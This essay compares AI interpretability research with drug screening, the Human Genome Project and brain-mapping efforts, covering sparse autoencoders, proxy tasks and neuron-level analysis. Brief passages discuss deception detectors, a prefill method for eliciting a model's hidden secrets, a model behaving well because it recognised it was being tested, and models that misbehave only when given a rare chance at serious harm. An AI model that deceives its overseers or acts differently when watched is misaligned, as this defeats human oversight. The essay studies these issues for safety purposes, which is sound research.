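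They suspect that predictive validity has fallen because once researchers have a test that reliably identifies treatments for a disease, they find the treatments and move on to diseases for which the tests are poor. Managers may have made this worse, since it is easy to report how many compounds a laboratory has screened and very hard to report how well its tests predict anything. This history is a hypothesis, because measuring predictive validity accurately would require giving people a large number of compounds, including many that had failed the test. The model shows that a modest decline in predictive validity could cancel out enormous gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened.

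Knowledge of mechanisms can improve a test, so this is not an argument for phenotypic screening in general. Drug approvals rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for particular cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Genetic evidence can also help companies choose better targets. Research on cystic fibrosis combined the two approaches. Researchers knew which gene was faulty, so they screened compounds on cells that carried patients' mutations, without specifying how a compound should help. Unexpectedly, some of the compounds they found helped the faulty protein fold correctly. A three-drug combination that includes such compounds was approved in 2019 and is suitable for about 90% of patients.

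### What sparse autoencoders were good for

Behavioural tests of a language model resemble phenotypic screens. Researchers give the model a situation, watch what it does, and adjust its training or instructions until it behaves better. Mechanistic methods are more like target-based discovery, because researchers look for the responsible feature or circuit and then act on it. The comparison is rough. A probe falls in between, since researchers often train it on examples labelled by behaviour.

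The Google DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders shows what can happen when researchers optimize a measure without knowing its predictive validity. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that these autoencoders could find readable features in a small model. For much of 2024, the DeepMind team tried to reduce the autoencoders' approximation error while keeping the same number of active features. They succeeded, and showed that the method still worked on very large models. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a smaller error helped. The team later concluded that in the first six months they had learned little about whether autoencoders could make a model's activations understandable.

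The team then tried a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. They published the negative results in March 2025. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds of request. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the classifier did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

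The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, **â**, instead of the original activations, **a**. This probe did worse on unfamiliar requests too, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the information that mattered. The researchers could already see the approximation error, but they needed a task to learn that this particular loss was important.

Other tasks gave similar results. Eoin Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by suppressing autoencoder features, and found that this damaged the model's other abilities at least as much as an existing method did. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets, including ones with scarce or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for those built on autoencoders. The DeepMind team mentions one exception, a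 study in which autoencoder features made better detectors of personal information, but worse ones when the text was all in English.

Autoencoders were more useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. While building the harmful-request classifier, the team used autoencoder features to find misleading patterns in the training data. It removed these before the final comparison, which made the test slightly unfair to autoencoders, because an ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the patterns. Researchers have also used autoencoders to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and have used related methods to show a model planning ahead. The DeepMind team now recommends using autoencoders to explore, and building a dataset and training a probe to detect something specific. Phenotypic screening has a similar role in drug discovery,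 where it is most valuable when nobody knows a good target, but unlike autoencoders it does not look at the mechanism.

### Choosing a proxy task

The team's remedy is to use proxy tasks, which work only if they have high predictive validity themselves. A task qualifies if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal. Reducing approximation error doesn't qualify, because the team can't name a safety goal that it clearly leads to. Finding a goal planted in a model does, unless a search of the training data would reveal it.

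The task does not have to involve an application. If researchers think they understand why a model does something, they can predict what will happen when they change part of it, and then make the change. Sheltzer's group ran this kind of test when they deleted the gene for MELK. Leo Gao, who wants strict tests of explanations, could probably accept a rule this mild, since it only requires a prediction that could fail.

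Nanda and his colleagues also advise researchers to try simple methods first, even on problems chosen because interpretability seemed likely to help. They suggest prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, training a probe and trying steering before building anything more complicated. Another simple method is to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team was surprised to find this was among the best ways to get a model to reveal information it had learned to keep secret. They welcome complicated methods that beat the simple ones on a task that matters, but without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether the complexity helped.

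The team warns that researchers can also optimize a proxy task too hard. A lie detector might learn to recognize models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives people without writing anything like this. The team therefore recommends that researchers regularly look for ways they could improve on the proxy task without getting closer to the goal, test on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative.

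In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the lie detector's score correlates strongly with the benchmark but weakly with deception. Improving the score from 90% to 99% on that benchmark is like screening a hundred times as many compounds with a poor test. AI safety researchers have a harder version of the drug companies' problem because the outcome they care about involves models that don't exist yet, so they can't measure the correlation and have to estimate it.

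Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug researchers in a similar position take diseases that already have good drugs and check which existing tests would have picked those drugs. Interpretability researchers could do something similar with problems that were hard a year or two ago and that people now understand, such as a fault in an old model whose cause later became clear. They could rank several methods on an artificial task and check whether the ranking holds on the real faults. A ranking based on a handful of cases would be uncertain, but they would still learn more from it than from another improvement in the score on the artificial task.

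### Judging research by the actions it makes possible

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a similar standard for the whole field. It calls research actionable if its insights inform decisions outside interpretability, such as how to train a model or whether to release it. It grades work on how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested whether it helps. A method for changing a fact stored in a model, with measurements of what else changes, would score high on both, while a statement like "This could inform safety research" would score low.

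The paper argues that interpretability lacks the discipline of benchmarks, which in the rest of machine learning usually require a new method to beat the old ones. Journals and conferences will publish a new interpretability method that nobody has used for anything, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. The paper suggests that researchers compare their methods with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, which often control a model better, and check whether their methods damage the model's other abilities.

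*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warned that pursuing measured performance would crowd out understanding. Drug companies offer some support for this. Their managers could count compounds, so they rewarded people for screening more of them, and neglected predictive validity without meaning to. A research group that needs to show a gain on a task before the next deadline has a similar reason to stop as soon as something works.

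The paper replies that the two aims support each other, because a successful application is evidence that an insight is real, but this is only sometimes true. The cancer drugs that Sheltzer's group tested worked, at least in a dish, although the explanations behind them were false. In model editing, researchers had located facts in particular layers of a language model and then changed those facts by altering the weights there, which seemed to confirm the locations. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that edits often worked just as well in other layers, and that the location method was almost no help in choosing where to edit. The edits were useful, but they were not good evidence that the facts were stored in those layers. To get good evidence for an explanation, researchers have to work out what would happen if it were wrong, and test for that.

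A strict version of the standard would also have blocked some of the work that led to useful methods. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns and returns associated information. They did not propose a specific use, so their paper would have scored low on both scales, but it helped to inspire the editing methods that came a year later. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites this example and calls such exploratory work essential. But a reviewer who can accept only one of two papers will probably prefer the one with the better score. Conferences could reduce this problem by judging exploratory papers on whether they make predictions that could fail, and keeping the tougher comparisons for papers that claim to be useful.

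### Where models differ from drugs

Doctors can safely use many drugs without knowing how they work. Of the 33 first-in-class drugs in the Novartis study that were discovered without a target, nine still had an unclear or unknown mechanism. Lenalidomide, a blood cancer drug with sales of more than $12 billion in 2020, was on the market for several years before researchers discovered how it works. If a large randomized trial shows that a drug helps patients, it will probably help similar patients too, because the molecule stays the same and human bodies change very little from one decade to the next.

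The qualification "like them" is important. Lenalidomide is a modified form of thalidomide, which a West German company began selling as a sedative in 1957. Thalidomide seemed extremely safe, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, mostly of the limbs. The earlier tests had not covered pregnancy, and rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than people. Researchers eventually found that thalidomide causes cells to destroy proteins that an embryo needs, and that a small difference in one protein helps protect mice. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the tests had too narrow a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which their predictions hold. In this case, researchers needed to understand the mechanism to explain the limits of that range.

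With AI models, the boundary is harder to find and moves more often. A good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, just as regulators would not have approved lenalidomide based on trials of thalidomide. Unlike a compound, which acts the same way in or out of a trial, a model can respond to the test itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it recognized Anthropic's scenarios and behaved well in them. Regulators can withdraw a drug after the first reports of harm, but if a model behaves badly only when it has a rare opportunity to do serious damage, there might be no earlier warning.

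These are reasons to want evidence from inside the model, but internal methods have limited predictive validity too. A probe that detects deception in models trained to deceive may miss it in a model that learned to deceive in some other way. Internal methods can still help because they can make different mistakes from behavioral tests. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, adding a second test helps most when its results agree with the outcome but not with the first test. A second test that mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly can make decisions worse.

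Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal method misses 30%. If the mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 3%. If the internal method catches only models that the behavioural tests would have caught anyway, the two together still miss 10%. So an internal method could be well worth having even if it misses more than behavioural tests do, and a benchmark that scores each method separately would not show this. Researchers could measure the overlap today on models with planted problems, by taking the problems that behavioural tests miss and counting how many the internal method finds.

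## The Human Genome Project and complete catalogues of parts

Much of the genetic evidence that drug companies use to choose targets depends on the Human Genome Project. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists read most of the roughly 3 billion letters in human DNA, without first saying what they expected to find. Some interpretability researchers hope to catalogue a neural network just as thoroughly. When an investor compared the two efforts on Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, replied that his company thinks about the analogy a lot. According to the host, Ho expects people to fully decode neural networks by 2028.

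### A project with a checkable end

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The planners of the Human Genome Project told Congress that reading the sequence of these units in human DNA would cost about $3 billion and take until 2005. The scientists finished in April 2003 and spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's press release *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

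Each letter in the sequence is either right or wrong, and another laboratory can check it by reading the same DNA again. The project's leaders called a sequence finished if it had fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and no gaps except where the technology of the time failed. That standard allowed up to 300,000 errors in the whole genome, but anyone could measure whether a sequencing centre had met it. Other targets were just as definite. For example, the Department of Energy's *Research Goals* lists a cost below 25 cents per finished letter, and the centres got it below 9 cents.

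According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, the "finished" sequence of 2003 covered 92% of the genome, and another consortium read the rest only in 2022. Fewer than 400 gaps remained in 2003, so scientists could list what was missing.

The project gained a rival in 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera Genomics, a company that planned to sequence the genome within three years. The public centres divided the genome into large pieces, mapped them, and then broke up and sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to join the fragments where they overlapped. The geneticist Eric Lander, quoted in Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, compared Celera's method to shredding many copies of a book and reassembling one copy sentence by sentence.

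The public project and Celera both announced drafts on 26 June 2000. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* reports the criticism that Celera could not have finished so fast without the public project's data, so its draft was not a clean test of its method. The race probably sped up the work, since the public centres changed their plans and produced a rough draft first.

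### The case against the project

In *The human genome project*, Rechsteiner (1990), a biochemist at the University of Utah, described the plan to fellow biologists as "mediocre science, terrible science policy." His letter started a campaign. Utz reports in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea* that 55 people at 33 institutions wrote to the NIH to object.

Rechsteiner calculated that the project's $200 million a year would pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants. He expected the work to be such drudgery that it would train technicians instead of scientists. About 95% of the genome did not code for proteins, and many biologists thought that part was junk. Researchers had already used a rough map to find the cystic fibrosis gene, so he wanted a better map and a search for particular disease genes. He also worried that the project would never end, because its leaders could announce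 after 15 years that they were only half finished.

He was wrong about the ending, and some of his allies later changed their minds about the project's value. Janet Stavnezer, who had called most of the genome junk "as far as we can tell", told Utz decades later that the project had been important and wonderful. The biologist David Baltimore had estimated that sequencing would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* points out that this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. It is harder to judge whether the project displaced better biology, because Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, so ordinary grants grew at the same time.

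Rechsteiner's best argument was that knowing a gene's sequence does not guarantee a treatment. His example was RAS, a family of proteins that drive many cancers. By 1990 researchers had known the sequence and detailed structure of a RAS protein for several years, but had no drug for it. In 2021 American regulators approved the first drug that acts directly on a RAS protein.

### Fewer genes, and variants that explained little

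From 2000, geneticists bet on how many genes the human genome would contain. The average guess was about 60,000, and the lowest, 25,947, won in 2003. The current count of human protein-coding genes is a little under 20,000, about as many as in a worm one millimetre long. The number of parts is evidently a poor guide to how complicated an organism is.

The next disappointment concerned heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 80%. With the sequence and a map of the places where people's DNA commonly differs, researchers could compare thousands of people at hundreds of thousands of these places. By 2008 they had found about 40 common variants linked to height, which together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in height.

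The arithmetic shows why. In the standard model, each copy of a variant adds a fixed amount β to a person's height, measured in standard deviations. If a fraction *p* of the copies in the population are of that variant, it accounts for this share of the variation:

2*p*(1 − *p*)β²

A variant with *p* = ½ that adds 0.05 standard deviations, or about a third of a centimetre, accounts for 0.125%. Forty such variants together account for 5%.

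Much of the "missing" heritability came from thousands of variants with effects too small for the early studies to detect. In 2022, 19 years after the sequence was finished, Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people to identify 12,111 variants that accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10–20% among people of other ancestries. One reason for the difference is that many of these variants merely tend to occur alongside nearby ones that affect height, and this pattern varies between populations. Geneticists could predict a good deal without knowing what most of the variants did, but their predictions transferred poorly to other populations, as Leo Gao would expect of knowledge without a mechanism.

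### The dispute over ENCODE

A follow-up project called ENCODE set out to find the working parts of the genome. In 2012 its researchers reported that they could assign biochemical functions to 80% of it. They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if they detected activity in at least one type of cell, such as a protein attaching to the DNA or the cell copying it into RNA.

Dan Graur and other critics replied that a cell can do something to a piece of DNA without needing it. They counted DNA as functional only if natural selection preserves it, so the two sides were largely measuring different things and calling both "function". Comparisons between species put the preserved share of the genome at around 10%. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed, as a control, putting a million letters of random DNA into a human cell and running ENCODE's tests on them. If random DNA also looked active, activity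 alone would be poor evidence of function. In 2014 leading ENCODE scientists accepted that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence each identify different parts of the genome.

### What the sequence was good for

The cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 by 2019, meeting a goal NHGRI had set in 2003. Most of the fall came from new machines that read millions of short fragments at once. These machines work much better with the project's reference sequence, which lets a computer determine where each fragment belongs.

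Medical benefits took longer. These examples are all successes, and researchers found the first two genes before the project began.

| Discovery | First treatment aimed at it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human RAS cancer gene, 1982 | Sotorasib, 2021 | 39 years |
| Cystic fibrosis gene, 1989 | Ivacaftor, 2012 | 23 years |
| *PCSK9*'s effect on cholesterol, 2003 | Two antibody drugs, 2015 | 12 years |
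| *BCL11A*'s effect on blood haemoglobin, 2007 | A gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, 2023 | 16 years |

The sickle cell treatment cuts a stretch of DNA that controls *BCL11A* but does not code for a protein, the kind of DNA that Rechsteiner's generation called junk.

The best evidence of a general benefit comes from Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024), who compared drug programmes with and without genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Programmes with this evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval. If 10% of unsupported programmes succeeded, 26% of supported ones would, so most would still fail. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible, but it did not depend on the size of the genetic effect, so a variant that changes disease risk only slightly can still point to a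 good target. These results suggest that genetics is the kind of better test that Scannell and Bosley were looking for, although the comparison was not an experiment.

People had hoped that a list of parts, an account of what each part does and the ability to predict the whole would arrive together. When the sequence was finished, Lander said that "knowledge of all the components of the cells" would let biologists tackle problems at the most fundamental level. In 2016 scientists at Venter's institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had the complete list because they had made the genome themselves, but they did not know what 149 of the genes did. Geneticists could partly predict height while knowing what very few of the parts involved did.

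### Dictionaries of features

Anthropic's researchers produced the best-known catalogue of a language model's features in May 2024, when they trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. They wanted to know whether a method that had worked on a one-layer model would also work on a large one. The autoencoders had room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and many of the features were interpretable. One was active when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in text or in pictures.

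Nobody knew how many features the dictionaries were missing. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. It was also unclear what counted as one feature, because a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Sequencing more of a genome, by contrast, adds letters without splitting those already read.

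Interpretability has a close equivalent of Eddy's control experiment. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and obtained features that score about as well on the usual overall measures as features from trained transformers. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned, but those scores are often not enough to identify which ones.

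### The return to single neurons

Researchers had turned from single neurons to dictionaries because of superposition. Most layers of a language model contain a block of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the model's current state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the state. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

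By 2026 several groups disagreed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that they could describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as autoencoder features, and that around 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most neurons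 with odd mixtures started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In a 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata credits newer models and better tools for the change, but the two figures also come from different scoring methods. He admits that his figure depends on what counts as a single thing. His *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone else might count as separate things.

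Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), working at Goodfire, made more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. The description "cooking" would do well for a neuron that responds only to baking, because most random text is about neither. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is harder to do with a vague description. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

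Anthropic published related work in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's state as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

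In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had been.

### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a person could not follow that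 many at once. Software might be able to, but its users would have to trust its summary.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results came from. Safety researchers worry most about unusual situations, so the critic wants tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Minikel's comparison was persuasive because it used an outcome that geneticists did not control. Similarly, a neuron's description would be more persuasive if it predicted behaviour on texts like these.

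The return to neurons does not necessarily mean that the idea of superposition was wrong. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the state that the layers share, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much noise. Directions in that shared state also have problems as units. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third. He went looking for such vectors, so they may be rare. Still, they show that knowing what two vectors do separately may not be enough to predict what they do together.

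### Genes changed, but letters did not

Biologists have also changed their idea of their basic unit, the gene. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909, it meant whatever parents pass on that affects a trait, and he did not claim to know what it was made of. In the 1940s George Beadle and Edward Tatum proposed that each gene controls one enzyme. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used a virus that infects bacteria to show that the smallest piece of DNA that can mutate is far smaller than the piece that performs a function. Biologists had tended to treat the two as the same unit. In 1977 researchers discovered that many genes come in separated pieces. Cells can join the pieces in different ways, so one gene can produce several proteins.

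Genetics made progress throughout, partly because each definition came with an experiment for applying it. Neurons, features and circuits could similarly be useful for different purposes. But CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what computation in a network consists of, including where one circuit ends and another begins.

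The Human Genome Project did not have to wait for biologists to agree on what a gene was, because its unit was the DNA letter. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the weight, and developers have a complete and exact list of the weights from the start. Interpretability researchers want a list more like the one ENCODE's scientists wanted, which would identify the parts that matter and what they do. Such a list for a network may lack the agreed unit and defined endpoint that the Human Genome Project had.

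A catalogue of a network also goes out of date much sooner than a reference genome. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand, so one reference sequence is useful for everybody, and biologists still use an updated version of the one from 2003. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, 14 months after publishing the model's dictionaries.

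## Wiring diagrams and simulations of brains

A list of parts does not explain how the parts work together. Neuroscientists have faced this problem since 1986, when John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first connectome, a complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. It mapped *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Forty years later, no accepted model predicts everything the worm does.

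### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The worm has 302 neurons. White and his colleagues cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices through an electron microscope, and followed each nerve fibre by hand from one photograph to the next. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that affects another neuron, and about 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

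The map helped answer narrow questions even before it was complete. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to list the neurons that might make a worm back away from a touch on the head. They then killed candidates with a laser to find out which ones mattered.

The photographs don't contain enough information to predict the worm's behaviour in general. They don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. In the toy network that scored film reviews, the connection from *h* to the score had a weight of −2, so "not good" scored −1. With a weight of +2, the wiring diagram would look the same, but "not good" would score +3. Ten connections of unknown sign allow 1,024 different circuits, without counting differences in strength.

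Neurons also affect each other without any wiring, by releasing small proteins that drift to other cells. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because of signals outside the synapses, some of which took less than a second.

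Measuring the strength of every connection in one animal might not be enough. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that helps control a crustacean's stomach. Versions with very different connection strengths produced almost the same rhythm. A modeller who averages measurements from several animals can therefore end up with a circuit that doesn't work in any of them.

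Partial models exist. In 2024, researchers in Beijing connected a simulation of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which crawled towards food in a realistic zigzag.

Interpretability researchers know the sign and size of every weight from the start, but the weights can still mislead them. Because of superposition, two components that never act together on real text may have a large effective weight between them, which Anthropic calls an interference weight. A researcher who studied the model's wiring without running the model could mistake interference weights for part of a circuit.

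### Flies and mice

The FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and scientists and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Another program used the images to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and was right for about 94% of the neurons that researchers could check. Researchers could then make a good guess about which connections excite and which inhibit, information that the worm's map had lacked.

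Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the map to simulate nearly the whole brain. In their model, every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back to its resting level between signals, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The size of each push is the number of synapses between the sending and receiving neurons multiplied by a constant that is the same for the entire brain.

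When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons could trigger feeding, and about nine in ten of the predictions the team tested by activating neurons in living flies were right. This is impressive for such a simple model, but feeding and grooming involve fairly short paths from sensation to movement. The model leaves out gap junctions, chemicals that drift between neurons, and hunger, so it could not explain why a well-fed fly ignores sugar.

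Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion. The wiring left about 700 of the model's numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, so the researchers set them by training the model to detect motion in videos. Without any training on recordings from flies, the model predicted how real cells behave, including which ones respond to moving bright edges and which to moving dark ones. Its predictions agreed with results from 26 earlier studies. The wiring was much more informative when combined with a good theory of what the circuit was for.

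Mouse brains are harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even after accounting for which ones lie close enough to touch. This is a useful general rule, but it doesn't explain what the circuit computes. An American intelligence research agency had started the programme in 2016 in the hope of improving machine learning. Machine learning advanced enormously over the next nine years, but not because of the programme.

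In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's fly model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The brain map does not include the nerve cord, which coordinates a fly's legs, so other software had to generate the leg movements. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the model can select between a few behaviours than that anyone has copied a fly.

### The Human Brain Project

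Some neuroscientists didn't want to wait for complete maps. Henry Markram, who had been simulating rat brain tissue in Switzerland since 2005, said in a 2009 TED talk that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship programmes, each expected to cost up to €1 billion over a decade. Markram planned to combine existing knowledge about neurons, from genes upwards, into a simulation and run it on a supercomputer.

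Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and language, from its core plans. More than 800 scientists eventually signed an open letter that criticized its narrow approach and management and threatened a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. Markram and the other two members of the executive board gave up their control, and the project turned to shared databases, brain atlases and software.

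Later that year Markram's Swiss group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. It reproduced several laboratory findings that the group had not used to build it. Critics asked what the group had learned from it about how the cortex works, since nobody could say what this piece of tissue was supposed to compute.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having spent about €607 million without simulating a human brain. It had produced a detailed atlas of the brain's regions, and doctors were testing its models of individual patients' brains as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Scientists whom *Nature* interviewed that year valued such results, but some thought nobody had put them together.

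Like the leaders of the American search for human cancer viruses, the project's leaders promised to reach their goal by a set date, although nobody could calculate whether their approach would get them there. They also had no good test of success, because a brain simulation can match thousands of measurements of single cells and still fail to think. When the project began, researchers had already spent 27 years trying to work out the worm's behaviour from its wiring, which should have made the project's leaders cautious about a brain with 86 billion neurons. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, still include detailed brain simulation among possible routes to safer AI, but expect it to be many years away.

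### A microprocessor that plays Donkey Kong

Better data might not have been enough. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik wrote an essay asking whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists buying hundreds of identical radios, sorting the parts by colour and shape, and removing them one at a time to see which were essential. They would publish many papers but still be unable to repair a radio whose parts were all present but out of tune. An engineer could, because engineers have a formal language for describing circuits.

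Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this idea into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and games consoles. They recorded every transistor as the simulated chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that people understand this chip "on every level", so they could check each result against how the chip actually works.

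| Analysis | Result | Why it was misleading or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent "types" of transistor | The chip contains only a few physical kinds, and the groups did not reveal what each one does |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 broke every game, and the rest broke one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
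| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness | They had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of switching and have no function |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Apparent flows of information between regions | Some matched real connections, but not the calculation those connections perform |
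| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These are real parts of the chip, but they explain little about how it runs a program |

The removal experiment most resembles work on neural networks. A transistor that is essential only for Donkey Kong might do a small job, such as carrying a digit in one type of addition, that Donkey Kong needs and the other two games don't. A neuroscientist who found it might call it the Donkey Kong transistor, even though the game is stored in memory outside the chip. Testing a fourth game might suggest a different role for it.

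Jonas, on his laboratory's page *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, says the aim was to highlight weaknesses in what people call "understanding" when they apply current methods to large datasets. Critics replied that a brain is not much like a chip, because a chip runs to a clock and often fails if one part breaks, while a brain is noisy and can usually survive losing a neuron. They added that good neuroscientists design experiments to distinguish between explanations, instead of recording three complicated behaviours and running every analysis they have. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that engineers understand a chip as a hierarchy, in which transistors form gates and gates form larger modules, but nobody knows whether a brain has such a structure.

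These are good reasons not to conclude that neuroscience is hopeless, but they are a weaker defence of the individual methods, which produced plausible results from perfect data without revealing how the chip worked. The analyses lacked the idea of a machine that follows stored instructions, and more recordings of the same kind would not have supplied it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

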